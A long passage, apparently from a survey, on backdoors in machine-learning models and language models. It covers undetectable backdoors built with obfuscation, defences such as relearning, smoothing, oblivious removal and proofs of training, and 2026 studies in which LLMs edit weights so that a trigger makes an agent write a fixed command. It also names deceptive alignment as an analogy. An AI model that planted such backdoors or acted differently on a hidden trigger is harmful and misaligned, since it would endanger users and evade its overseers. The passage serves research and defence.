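An auditor who could tell the top circuit from the bottom one could also tell apart at least one neighbouring pair, and so break either the generator or the obfuscator. The backdoor is therefore white-box undetectable among obfuscated networks.

This proof would not work with a signature check alone. Valid signatures always exist, even if nobody without the key can find them, so a circuit with the check never computes exactly the same function as one without it. Kalavasis and colleagues also explain that an arbitrary hard logic puzzle could not replace the generator, because logic puzzles are believed to be hard in the worst case, but a backdoor needs randomly drawn puzzles that are hard in typical cases.

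The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable as well as white-box undetectable, two properties that Goldwasser and colleagues had achieved only in separate constructions. But every triggered input contains the same seed. If the bank catches one of Snoogle's clients and learns where in the application the seed is, it can reject every later application with that seed, though it still cannot trigger the backdoor for anyone else. The simpler signature backdoor does not have this weakness. Kalavasis and colleagues also concede that adding noise to the input would overwrite the digits that carry the trigger, though they expect an attacker could adapt.

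### The version for language models

Text has no trailing digits in which to hide a seed, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which takes a prompt and a string of bits and returns an altered but innocent-looking prompt with the bits hidden in it. A matching function recovers the bits. The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one. The delivered model decodes every prompt it receives, and if the result passes the seed check, the malicious model answers. After obfuscation, no efficient auditor can tell the delivered model from an obfuscated honest one.

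The paper does not construct the steganographic function. Its only example is a code in which a word's correct spelling stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A random 128-bit seed would then need 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled, which any reader would notice. A better code might be less conspicuous. The paper also omits the signature, because it is unclear which part of a text the signature should cover, and leaves non-replicability for language models to future work. Someone who extracts the seed from one triggered prompt could therefore put it into others.

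The work on language models is purely theoretical. It shows that the proof for classifiers carries over if the steganographic function exists, but someone would still have to obfuscate a circuit the size of a language model.

### The honest model has to be obfuscated too

These proofs compare backdoored networks with clean networks that are also obfuscated. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this makes even the honest models contrived and far too inefficient for practical use. A bank that expects an ordinary network will immediately notice an obfuscated one, and can refuse it even if it cannot prove that there is a backdoor. The obfuscator's guarantee also covers only programs of equal size, so honest suppliers would have to pad their circuits to match the size of backdoored ones.

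Kalavasis and colleagues answer that suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate honest models, because readable weights can expose trade secrets and private training data. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code and keeping the source code private. They argue that successful obfuscation would let a company release its model without revealing any more than the model's answers do. But that would require virtual black-box obfuscation, which is impossible in general, and indistinguishability obfuscation gives a weaker guarantee. Their argument may become stronger if obfuscation ever takes much less computation. For now, no supplier has a reason to deliver an obfuscated model, so a buyer who received one would have good reason to ask why.

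### A game in which the trigger is random

In the work of Christiano and colleagues, the defender does not have to judge the model in advance. The defender receives a model together with one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class of functions.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
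3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender has white-box access to the function, can draw more inputs from $D$, and must say which pair it is.

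The trigger $x^*$ must be random, and the attacker must choose $f$ before seeing it. Suppose that every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew $x^*$ could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random input. This would in effect remove a backdoor from $f$ rather than put one into $f^*$. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it had.

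When the rules are in the right order, the attacker must fix $f$ first and can then make $f^*$ differ from it on $x^*$ only by moving the 1 to $x^*$. The defender almost always wins by flagging any input on which the function outputs 1.

### Relearning the function

The result for defenders with unlimited computing power depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, the class of rules "approve if the income is at least $t$" has a VC dimension of 1. Such rules can approve or refuse any single income, but none can approve the lower of two incomes and refuse the higher.

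For a class of functions with VC dimension $d$ and a backdoor that affects a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender wins with a probability between $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ and $1 - \tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, as long as these values are above one half. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender's chance of winning is between 98.5% and 99.95%. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game because the attacker has fewer functions to choose from. With a VC dimension of a million, the lower bound is better than guessing only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 30 million.

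The defence relearns the suspicious function from that function's own answers. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ ordinary inputs, or 200,000 for a backdoor that affects one input in a million, and labels them by running the suspicious function. There is at least an 80% chance that the backdoor affects none of these inputs, in which case the labels match the original function. The defender uses these labels to predict the original function's answer on the input being checked. After repeating this with many fresh samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the predictions and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspicious function's answer.

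A learning method is usually accurate on random inputs but may fail on particular ones. Because the trigger is random, the attacker cannot place it where the method is likely to be wrong.

To limit the defender, the attacker can take $d$ inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, choose an $f$ that gives a random pattern, and flip its answer on the trigger. The flipped pattern is just as random as the original, so the defender learns nothing from it.

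The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, but the defender can replace it with any efficient algorithm that learns the class from labelled examples. So any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The defender does not need the labelled triggers that Kaneko's lemma on poisoning requires, because running the suspicious function produces the labels.

The converse appears to be false. Christiano and colleagues prove this in a setting where programs can look up values of a truly random function. In that setting, a class of random-looking functions can be impossible to learn efficiently, but any two of its members disagree on about half of all inputs. No $f^*$ is therefore close enough to $f$ for the attacker to use, and the defender wins by accepting everything.

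### Checking how deep a decision tree goes

Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If every input is equally likely, the probability of reaching a particular leaf at depth 17, after testing 17 different bits, is $2^{-17}$, or about 1 in 130,000.

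The defender runs the tree once on the given input and flags it if it reaches a leaf that is too deep. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and an error of at most 1% on either kind of pair, the depth limit is 17 bits. An ordinary input has at most a 1% chance of being flagged, because at most 1,000 leaves are too deep and it reaches each with a probability below 1 in 100,000.

A trigger is also a random input, so in the original tree it has at least a 99% chance of reaching a leaf at depth 16 or less. The two trees give different answers on every input that reaches both this leaf and the trigger's leaf in the backdoored tree. If the latter were also at depth 16 or less, at least $2^{-32}$ of all inputs would reach both leaves. This is more than the defence's assumption allows, which is that the backdoor affects fewer than one input in $10^{10}$. The trigger's leaf in the backdoored tree must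 therefore be deep, and the defender flags it.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it is based on how the function reaches its answer, not on relearning the function. It runs the tree only on the one input, so no learning algorithm could be as fast, but it is hard to extend to other kinds of program. In Boolean formulas, looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of signals can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives each combination on at least an eighth of random inputs, although only one input triggers the backdoor. The rare condition is spread over the whole formula, so a defender might have to rewrite the formula before looking for it.

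### A class that no efficient defender can protect

Obfuscation defeats every efficient defender for circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker uses a pseudorandom function, which assigns each input a bit that looks random to anyone without the key. The function is "puncturable", meaning the attacker can make a modified key that works on every input except $x^*$ and reveals nothing useful about the bit at $x^*$.

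Suppose the function assigns the bits 1, 0, 0, 1 to the inputs 00, 01, 10, 11, and the randomly chosen trigger is 10. The original $f$ is the function with its full key, scrambled by the obfuscator. To make $f^*$, the attacker writes a program that uses the punctured key for the other three inputs and returns the wrong answer, 1, for 10, then scrambles it too. With a realistic input length $n$, the two functions differ on just one of $2^n$ inputs.

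The proof uses an intermediate program that contains the punctured key and the correct answer, 0. This program computes the same function as $f$, so the obfuscator hides the difference. Changing the 0 to a 1 then produces $f^*$. An efficient defender cannot notice this change, because the correct bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. Because the trigger $x^*$ is random, it has the same distribution as the ordinary input that comes with $f$. An efficient defender can therefore do little better than guess, whereas one with unlimited computing power would almost always win the game.

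The original function is also obfuscated, as in the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues. Its outputs look random, so it would be useless for approving loans. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for every polynomial-size circuit, but a defence may still work for the circuits people use in practice. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with few layers, which are hard to learn under a standard cryptographic assumption.

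### Why they study this game

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system cooperates when it detects signs of being in training and behaves uncooperatively otherwise. In the analogy, $D$ is the training data, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptive one and $x^*$ is an input on which $f^*$ misbehaves. Judging inputs as they arrive makes sense here because developers can monitor a model while it runs.

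They point out that the analogy with deceptive alignment fails because nobody draws the trigger at random there. The bad behaviour arises from the model's architecture and training. Relearning the model may therefore not help, because a similar learning process produced the deception. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might find the part of the model that recognises training, but they have few examples.

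"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" says that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like its obfuscated circuits, though a trained network could well be hard to read in a looser sense. Developers would also have the complete record of how the model was produced. The defender in the paper's game has no such record, and could easily detect the trigger if given the original, unpunctured key.

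## What can a user do about a backdoor that cannot be found?

A user who suspects a backdoor but cannot find it might try to erase it by fine-tuning the model on clean data. In Hong and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning only slightly weakened handcrafted backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it can fail completely, because an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it.

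### A network that further training cannot change

The attacker makes three copies of the network, runs them side by side on the same input and adds a neuron that takes a majority vote. The new network is about three times as large, has one more layer and computes the same function. The copies answer 0 or 1, and the last neuron outputs 1 if

$$1\cdot a + 1\cdot b + 1\cdot c \ge \tfrac32,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three answers.

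Suppose all three copies answer 1, so the total is 3. If changing one weight in the first copy makes that copy answer 0, the total falls to 2 and the vote is still 1. Changing that weight alone does not affect the output, so its gradient is zero. The last neuron's threshold can also move anywhere between 0 and 3 without changing the vote. Every gradient in the network is therefore zero, for any loss computed from the network's answers. This is also true on triggered inputs, so even a user who had the trigger and the correct labels could not train the backdoor away.

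The protection works only against changes to one weight at a time. If two copies change their answers together, the total is 1 and the vote flips. A user can therefore add noise to all the weights at once, or train with a method that shrinks every weight regardless of its gradient. But neither method targets the backdoor specifically, and Hong and colleagues' backdoors withstood about as much noise as the networks themselves did.

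A user with white-box access can delete two of the copies and the vote, then fine-tune the remaining copy. The user would easily notice the need for this, because the loss would not change during training. However, the remaining copy may contain a backdoor that resists training even without the other copies. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that most natural versions of their signature backdoor do, since the check stays inactive without a valid signature and so usually receives no gradient.

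The user could also train a new network on the old one's answers to ordinary inputs, which would almost never contain a valid signature. But this may take nearly as much work as training a model from scratch, which the user wanted to avoid.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

Smoothing leaves the model unchanged. The user makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on every copy and averages the answers.

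Suppose a loan application has 1,000 bits and contains a signature that covers all of it. The user makes many copies and flips each bit in each copy with a probability of 1%. The signature stays valid only if no bit flips, which happens in about one in 23,000 copies. Nearly all copies therefore get the honest model's answer, and so averaging the answers gives nearly the same result as the honest model would.

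An attacker who expects this noise can store every bit of the check's input five times and have the check use the majority value, which makes the trigger five times as large. With 1% noise, a majority of five is wrong about once in 100,000 times, so a check that needs 600 bits still passes on about 99.4% of the copies. The user can break the check again by flipping 20% of the bits, but even an honest model may not give useful results on an application with a fifth of its bits wrong.

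Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version for models whose output lies between −1 and 1. The smoothed model is

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[h(x+t)],$$

where each coordinate of the noise $t$ comes from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any two inputs,

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \le \frac{3.84}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

With σ = 20, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 1 can change the output by at most 0.19. For a trigger that moves it by 20, the bound is 3.84, which guarantees nothing because two outputs cannot differ by more than 2.

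Increasing the noise reduces accuracy. If the true answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and inputs have $d$ coordinates, the model's average error can grow by up to $2L\sigma\sqrt d$. With $d$ = 10,000 and $L$ = 0.00001, this bound is 0.04 for σ = 20. To limit the larger trigger's effect to 0.19 as well, the user would need σ = 400, which could increase the error by up to 0.8.

The limit on the trigger's effect holds for any model, including one the attacker built. The accuracy guarantee assumes that the true answer varies slowly and that inputs are spread evenly over some region, but the user can also measure the smoothed model's accuracy on test data. By the proof's estimate, getting the average to within 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 740 runs of the model per input.

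The guarantee is weak at realistic input sizes. In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, an attacker has to flip on the order of $\sqrt d$ bits of a $d$-bit input to change the smoothed output much. But if the original model's average error is 0.05, the guarantee with their constants covers a single flipped bit only when the input has at least about 9 billion bits. A tighter calculation of the same bound lowers this to about 17 million.

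The user also has to choose the amount of noise in advance, and Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that an attacker can build a backdoor to evade whatever amount is chosen. Smoothing does not help against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues either, because that backdoor gives nearly the same output for inputs that are far apart.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raise a more basic objection to smoothing. In their tax-office example, the supplier could keep a secret list of favoured people and make the fraud detector pass their returns and every similar return. These returns are so rare that the detector's measured accuracy hardly changes. Smoothing averages the detector's answers to nearby inputs, so if those answers are all wrong, the average is wrong too. To avoid this, the user has to query the model on inputs far from the suspicious one.

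### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

Many different functions are accurate enough to pass a buyer's test. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor as any procedure for choosing among these functions with bad intent, and their defence takes the choice away from the attacker.

For each task, the user fixes a "canonical" distribution of clean models, for example the models that the user's own honest training would produce. This distribution must not depend on the delivered model $\tilde f$. The removal procedure can query $\tilde f$ and draw labelled examples of the task. Its output must be accurate, and in the strongest version of the definition it must also satisfy

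$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\mathcal G_{\tilde f},\, \mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}\big) \le \mathrm{negl}(s) \quad\text{for every } \tilde f \text{ with error at most } \varepsilon_0.$$

Here $\mathcal G_{\tilde f}$ is the distribution of the procedure's output, $\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}$ is the canonical distribution, TV is the total variation distance and $s$ sets the level of security. Because the condition applies to every accurate $\tilde f$, an attacker gains nothing by knowing the procedure. The defence is called "oblivious" because the procedure does not detect whether there was a backdoor.

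The user can check the condition on the model's error with roughly $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ labelled examples instead of taking it on trust. The security assumption is that the true labels come close to following some simple kind of rule, and the attacker does not control those labels, even though they control the model.

A global removal procedure produces a complete clean model. A local one takes a single input and returns only the clean model's answer to it, which can require much less work. Either must require less work than training a new model, since otherwise the user could do that instead.

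### Why a planted error disappears

The basic method comes from work in the 1980s on correcting programs that are wrong on some inputs. It uses the fact that a linear function satisfies $f(x+r) = f(x) + f(r)$, and therefore

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r).$$

Suppose the inputs are pairs of digits and the true rule is $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 7x_2$, where we keep only the last digit of every result. For $x = (4, 2)$ the correct output is 6, because 12 + 14 = 26. The attacker's model outputs 1 for this input and is correct on the other 99 inputs.

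To avoid asking about $x = (4, 2)$ directly, the user picks a random pair, say $r = (5, 9)$, and asks about $r$ and $x + r = (9, 1)$. The model returns 8 and 4, both correct. Subtracting gives 4 − 8 = −4, which is the same as 6 when only last digits count, and 6 is the correct answer for (4, 2).

Only two of the 100 possible values of $r$ lead back to the planted error: (0, 0), which makes $x + r$ equal to $x$, and (4, 2) itself. The correction therefore fails at most 2% of the time. If the user repeats it with 15 random pairs and takes the most common result, the probability that at least eight are wrong is below one in a billion.

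Moving the wrong answer to a different input would not help the attacker. Each query by itself is equally likely to land on any input, so its chance of hitting a wrong answer is the model's overall error rate. The attacker can choose where the errors are, but the accuracy test limits how many there can be. With smoothing, by contrast, the attacker knows roughly where the user will query the model.

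### Correcting a prediction on real numbers

Real inputs usually have limits. If tests show that a model is accurate for inputs between 0 and 100, and the user wants to correct its answer at 90, adding $r = 40$ gives 130. That is outside the tested range, so the model could give any answer there.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this for inputs spread evenly over a bounded convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The user picks a random point $x$ in the region and draws a line from the suspicious input $x^*$ through $x$ to the boundary. The user then picks a second point on that line, choosing its distance $r$ from $x^*$ with a probability density proportional to $r^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. A uniform choice along the line would put too many points near $x^*$, because most of the region's volume is far from it. With the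 $r^{n-1}$ density, each of the two points is uniformly distributed over the region, so the model is probably right on both.

A linear function follows a straight line between these points, and the user can extend that line back to $x^*$. For example, if the model outputs 6.8 at distance 0.9 from $x^*$ and 6.2 at distance 0.6, the slope is 2 and the estimate at $x^*$ is 5. The user repeats this with many pairs of points and takes the median of the estimates.

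Extending the line magnifies small errors. If each of the two answers in the example can be off by 0.01, the result can be off by 0.05. The problem gets worse in high dimensions. With 100 coordinates, half of the random points are more than 99.3% of the way to the boundary, so the two points tend to be close together and far from $x^*$.

The theorem requires the delivered model to be within $\delta/(20n)$ of the true label on at least 99% of inputs, where $n$ is the number of coordinates. The true labels must also be within $\delta/(20n)$ of a linear function on at least 99% of inputs. The procedure's answer is then within $\delta$ of the linear function on every input, except with negligible probability. To correct a price to within \$1,000 when there are 100 coordinates, the model must usually be right to within 50 cents. The number of queries does not grow with the number of coordinates.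 The correction itself needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes about as many as there are coordinates.

The attacker can still steer the answer within the margin $\delta$. The user can limit this influence by rounding the answer to a grid with a random offset. If $\delta$ is \$1,000 and the grid steps are \$10,000, the attacker can change the rounded result at most about 10% of the time, but the rounding adds an error of up to \$10,000.

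An improved procedure removes any systematic bias if the noise in the true labels is independent and harmless. The user compares the model's answers with some labelled examples to estimate the bias that the attacker could have introduced, and subtracts it. The user then splits the corrected estimates into batches, takes the median of each batch and averages the medians. The more common method, taking the median of the batch averages, would fail if a third of the estimates were corrupted, because most batches would contain at least one extreme value. With $n$ coordinates, the improved procedure multiplies errors by about $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$, which is 63 instead of 100 for 100 coordinates. The attacker can still make the answers more variable.

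The method also works for polynomials of degree $d$. The user queries $d + 1$ points on a line and fits a curve through them, but the error can grow by a factor on the order of $(nd^2)^d$. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some such growth is unavoidable if the answer has to be close to the true polynomial. For example, in a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the function $1 - \|x\|^2$ equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.014 on half of all points. A model that always answers 0 would look fairly accurate whether the true function was this one or zero everywhere, yet those two functions differ by 1 at the centre.

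### Rebuilding a whole classifier

The global procedure applies to yes-or-no questions about inputs made of +1s and −1s. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of coordinates. The majority of three coordinates, for example, is

$$\mathrm{maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

The procedure requires every weight in the true rule to be either zero or at least some size $\tau$, here one half. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that changes the answer on 0.1% of them can change each weight by at most 0.002. The four nonzero weights therefore stay close to one half in size, and all others stay close to zero.

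The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard method from cryptography, uses queries to find the products with large weights. It returns the same four products wherever the attacker put the errors. The user then discards the delivered model's weights and estimates new ones from labelled examples. The attacker's choices have almost no influence on the result, so this procedure meets the strongest version of the definition.

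The class includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few coordinates. Researchers believe that some of these rules are infeasible to learn from random examples alone, so having a suspicious model can save much work. But the accuracy requirement soon becomes very strict. For the majority function, the theorem requires the model to be wrong on at most one input in 576. For a decision tree of depth 10 over 1,024 bits, the limit is about one in 38 million, and the true labels must also match the ideal rule that closely.

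### Which tasks could qualify?

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do not test their procedures on real data, and they leave open whether common real-world tasks meet the procedures' conditions. The most plausible candidates are probably tasks where the user controls the distribution of inputs. For example, an engineer might buy a fast model that imitates a slow simulation and test it on settings drawn evenly from a permitted range. If the simulation's output is nearly linear over that range, local removal could apply.

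The bank's classifier fits these assumptions poorly, because age, income and loan amount are neither independent nor evenly spread, and nobody knows a simple formula for who will repay. A user who does know that the truth is almost linear has less reason to buy a model, because they can often fit a linear function directly. Removal is more useful when labelled examples are expensive or when the rule is hard to learn without queries.

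Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the true labels have no structure, knowing the label of one input doesn't help predict any other, and querying the model is no better than collecting labelled examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also cite a 2009 theorem by Feldman that queries give essentially no advantage to a learner that must work for every possible distribution of inputs. Their procedures use only black-box access, so white-box access might allow defences for a wider range of tasks.

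### Proving that the training was honest

The user could instead demand proof of how the supplier trained the model. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the supplier first publishes commitments to the data and the starting weights, which are short fingerprints that fix the contents without revealing them. The supplier then writes each training step as a large set of equations for the network's outputs, the gradients and the weight updates, and proves that the committed values satisfy them. The user can check the proof without seeing the data or repeating the training.

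Such a proof would expose a supplier who edited the weights after training. It would not by itself expose the cosine backdoor, which enters through the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give three options: the user supplies the random numbers, the supplier proves that it drew them correctly, or several servers, at least one of which must be honest, generate them jointly.

A joint protocol can work like a coin toss by telephone. Snoogle picks a random string, say 0110, and sends the bank a commitment to it. The bank replies with its own string, 1011. Snoogle then reveals its string, and the training uses the combination 1101, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ. Since Snoogle committed to its string before seeing the bank's, it cannot steer the result.

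The proof also does not show whether the data are clean. If Snoogle supplies poisoned examples and trains on them exactly as declared, the proof is still valid. Goldwasser and colleagues see another limit when the user is buying expertise as well as computing power, because the user then has no agreed training procedure to check the supplier against. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) adds that these proofs do not hide the training procedure, which suppliers often treat as a trade secret.

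### What the proofs cost

Early systems mostly covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. Training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it is long and often randomised, and each step depends on earlier ones (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) report the figures below, but the times are not directly comparable because the hardware and settings differ.

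| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | Language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |
| VFT | One fine-tuning step | Size not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen texts | Language models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41–131 seconds, for the main operations |

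Checking a proof takes under 200 milliseconds for VFT and under half a second for zkLLMPoT, but producing one takes far longer. With VeriLoRA, proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, so proving 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours on one graphics processor. At the same ratio, proving a month of training would take 83 years on the same hardware. Liang and colleagues say that proving every step of a large language model's training is impractical with current techniques.

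VeriLoRA and VFT reduce the work by proving only that low-rank fine-tuning was done correctly. This kind of fine-tuning trains a small add-on while the base model stays fixed. The proof doesn't cover how the base model was made, so a backdoor already in it would remain.

Liang and colleagues have the supplier prove the model's test score instead of how it was trained. The supplier commits to the finished weights, an auditor without access to them then chooses test texts, and the supplier proves the model's score on those texts. This stops the supplier from swapping in a different model or tuning the model to the test. But a good score on texts without a trigger is no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

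Xia and colleagues also describe ways to check a computation with less overhead. Special hardware can certify which program ran, if the user trusts its manufacturer. Several providers can repeat the same run and settle any disagreement, which works if at least one is honest. In proof of learning, the supplier saves intermediate versions of the model, and a verifier reruns some of the training between them. This gives only statistical assurance, and if the verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences between machines, an attacker might be able to hide small edits within that tolerance. None of these three methods would catch rigged starting weights by itself.

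## Do these attacks apply to large language models?

Researchers have written backdoors directly into the weights of language models with up to 31 billion parameters. A transformer can contain a backdoor whose trigger no efficient search will find, even if the searcher can read every weight. But none of the proofs that a backdoor's existence can be hidden from an auditor with white-box access covers the kind of language model people use.

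The question matters because companies increasingly run models they have downloaded. In November 2026 The Record described a report in which two US House committee chairs found that startups and large American companies are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that the downloaded file is often a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy of the original release. If the model can run commands as an agent, whoever edited the weights can control what it does on the user's machine.

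### Writing the backdoor

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Each token starts as a list of numbers called its embedding, which a stack of blocks then updates. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer of neurons processes the result. After the last block, the model scores every token in its vocabulary.

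In 2020 Kurita and colleagues introduced "embedding surgery", which replaces a rare trigger word's embedding with the average embedding of words that suggest the attacker's answer. They combined it with training on poisoned data, so their attack was only partly a direct edit. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) says this early work showed that backdoors made by manipulating weights survive a user's fine-tuning better than those made by simple poisoning.

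The same survey describes BadEdit, a 2024 method that needs only about 15 samples. It treats a feed-forward layer's weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. In its simplest form, such an edit makes the activations $k$ that the trigger produces return a value $v^*$ of the attacker's choice:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\|k\|^2}.$$

Suppose $W$ leaves every input unchanged, $k$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $v^*$ is (3, 0). The edited $W$ maps $k$ to (3, 0) and still leaves the perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6) unchanged. But it maps (1, 0), which partly resembles $k$, to (2.44, −0.48). Text that produces activations similar to the trigger's can therefore set off part of the backdoor.

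Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) encountered this leakage in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*. They gave an inexpensive language model, DeepSeek Flash, the weights of a smaller model, several hundred labelled reviews and a plain English description of the backdoor. The backdoor was meant to make the smaller model label a positive review negative if "§" followed "Sentiment:", but not if "§§" or "§." did. The first edits raised the error rate on such near misses by 25 to 55 percentage points. DeepSeek Flash then tested its edits and adjusted them to cancel the response to near misses, which brought the increase below 4 points on average.

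In 17 of 18 sessions, the final edit was in the last block. By then attention has combined the symbol with its context, which makes the exact trigger easier to tell from similar strings. Most of these edits made small changes to nearly all of a matrix, but in one session DeepSeek Flash rewrote a single neuron, changing 6,144 of the edited model's 1.24 billion parameters. A session cost \$1.74 on average.

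*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote a backdoor into a small language model without running it, using only the model's weights and vocabulary and a description of the task. After the edit, the small model sorted all 1,710 test articles ending in the word "flag" under "Sports". Four other language models attempted the same edit, and none achieved a success rate above 3.5%. The result is evidence that the edit is possible, but the records do not show how often GPT-6 Astra would succeed if asked again.

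### One neuron for each word of a command

Zeng and colleagues edited larger models that can work as agents. The hidden behaviour was to write a fixed command, which a model has to do token by token. Even a short command can do serious damage, because it can download and run a much longer program.

In many current models, a feed-forward neuron has two sets of incoming weights, $w^g$ and $w^u$. For an input $h$ its activation is

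$$a(h) = \mathrm{SiLU}(\langle w^g, h\rangle)\,\langle w^u, h\rangle, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron multiplies its activation by a list of output weights and adds the result to the numbers the model uses to predict the next token.

Zeng and colleagues found neurons that the model hardly uses in its last block, and assigned one to each token of the command. Each neuron responds to the trigger together with the part of the command written so far. The first neuron's token therefore activates the second neuron, and so on until the command is complete.

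They also proved that one neuron per token of the command is enough under certain conditions, mainly that a flat boundary can separate the activations before each of those tokens from the activations on ordinary text. The construction in the proof makes the neuron's two sets of incoming weights equal. If the weighted sum is 4 on the trigger and −4 on ordinary text, the neuron's activation is 15.7 on the trigger and 0.29 on ordinary text. Doubling the weights changes these activations to 64.0 and 0.02, so larger weights strengthen the response to the trigger and weaken the response to ordinary text. Smooth functions like SiLU therefore don't prevent such edits, although they don't reduce the neuron's activation on ordinary text to exactly zero, as ReLU does.

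The table compares the results. The figures for DeepSeek Flash are the range of the three models' averages.

| Edited model | Editor | Hidden behaviour | Attack success rate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GPT-6 Astra | Sorts news under "Sports" | 100% | 0.02–0.11% of parameters |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B, SmolLM3-3B | DeepSeek Flash | Calls positive reviews negative | 98.5–99.8% | Usually one matrix, once a single neuron |
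| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | Zeng and colleagues | Writes a fixed command | 99.7% | 7 neurons |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Zeng and colleagues | Writes a fixed command | 83.7% | 6 neurons |

For the last two rows, Zeng and colleagues used about 2,400 recorded examples. With only 23 examples, the success rate was still 98.8% on the 8-billion-parameter model but fell to 51% on the larger one. The researchers never saw the command in sessions without the trigger. The edited 27-billion-parameter model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 before the edit, a difference that could be due to chance.

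These success rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers supplied the preceding text and checked the model's predictions, so they don't measure how often a freely acting agent would run the command. The edits also depend on the agent program's command format. One edit of the 27-billion-parameter model, meant to work across formats, produced the exact command in 26% and 75% of cases for two agent programs it had been fitted to, and in 40% for one it had not.

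Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, used gradients to choose which weights to edit and found that the results varied widely between models. Changing roughly 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters was enough to make it output a short fixed word when the trigger appeared, and its predictions on eight ordinary prompts barely changed. In GPT-2, the measured change on ordinary prompts was about 61,000 times as large.

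It is less clear whether these newer backdoors would survive fine-tuning. According to the survey, BadEdit's did, in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The main experiments of 2026 measure the models right after the edit, and Tanveer warns that persistence must be tested separately. A silent neuron is also less protected from fine-tuning with SiLU than with ReLU.

### A trigger that nobody can find

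Even ordinary triggers can be hard to find in a language model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) poisoned about 800 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and tried to recover the triggers. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a trigger, but they found other strings that got the models to ignore their safety training.

Testing candidates one by one found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the roughly 24,000 candidates. An auditor could test every one-token trigger in a vocabulary of 50,000, but there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token phrases, too many to test. These results cover only current search methods, and a better one might succeed.

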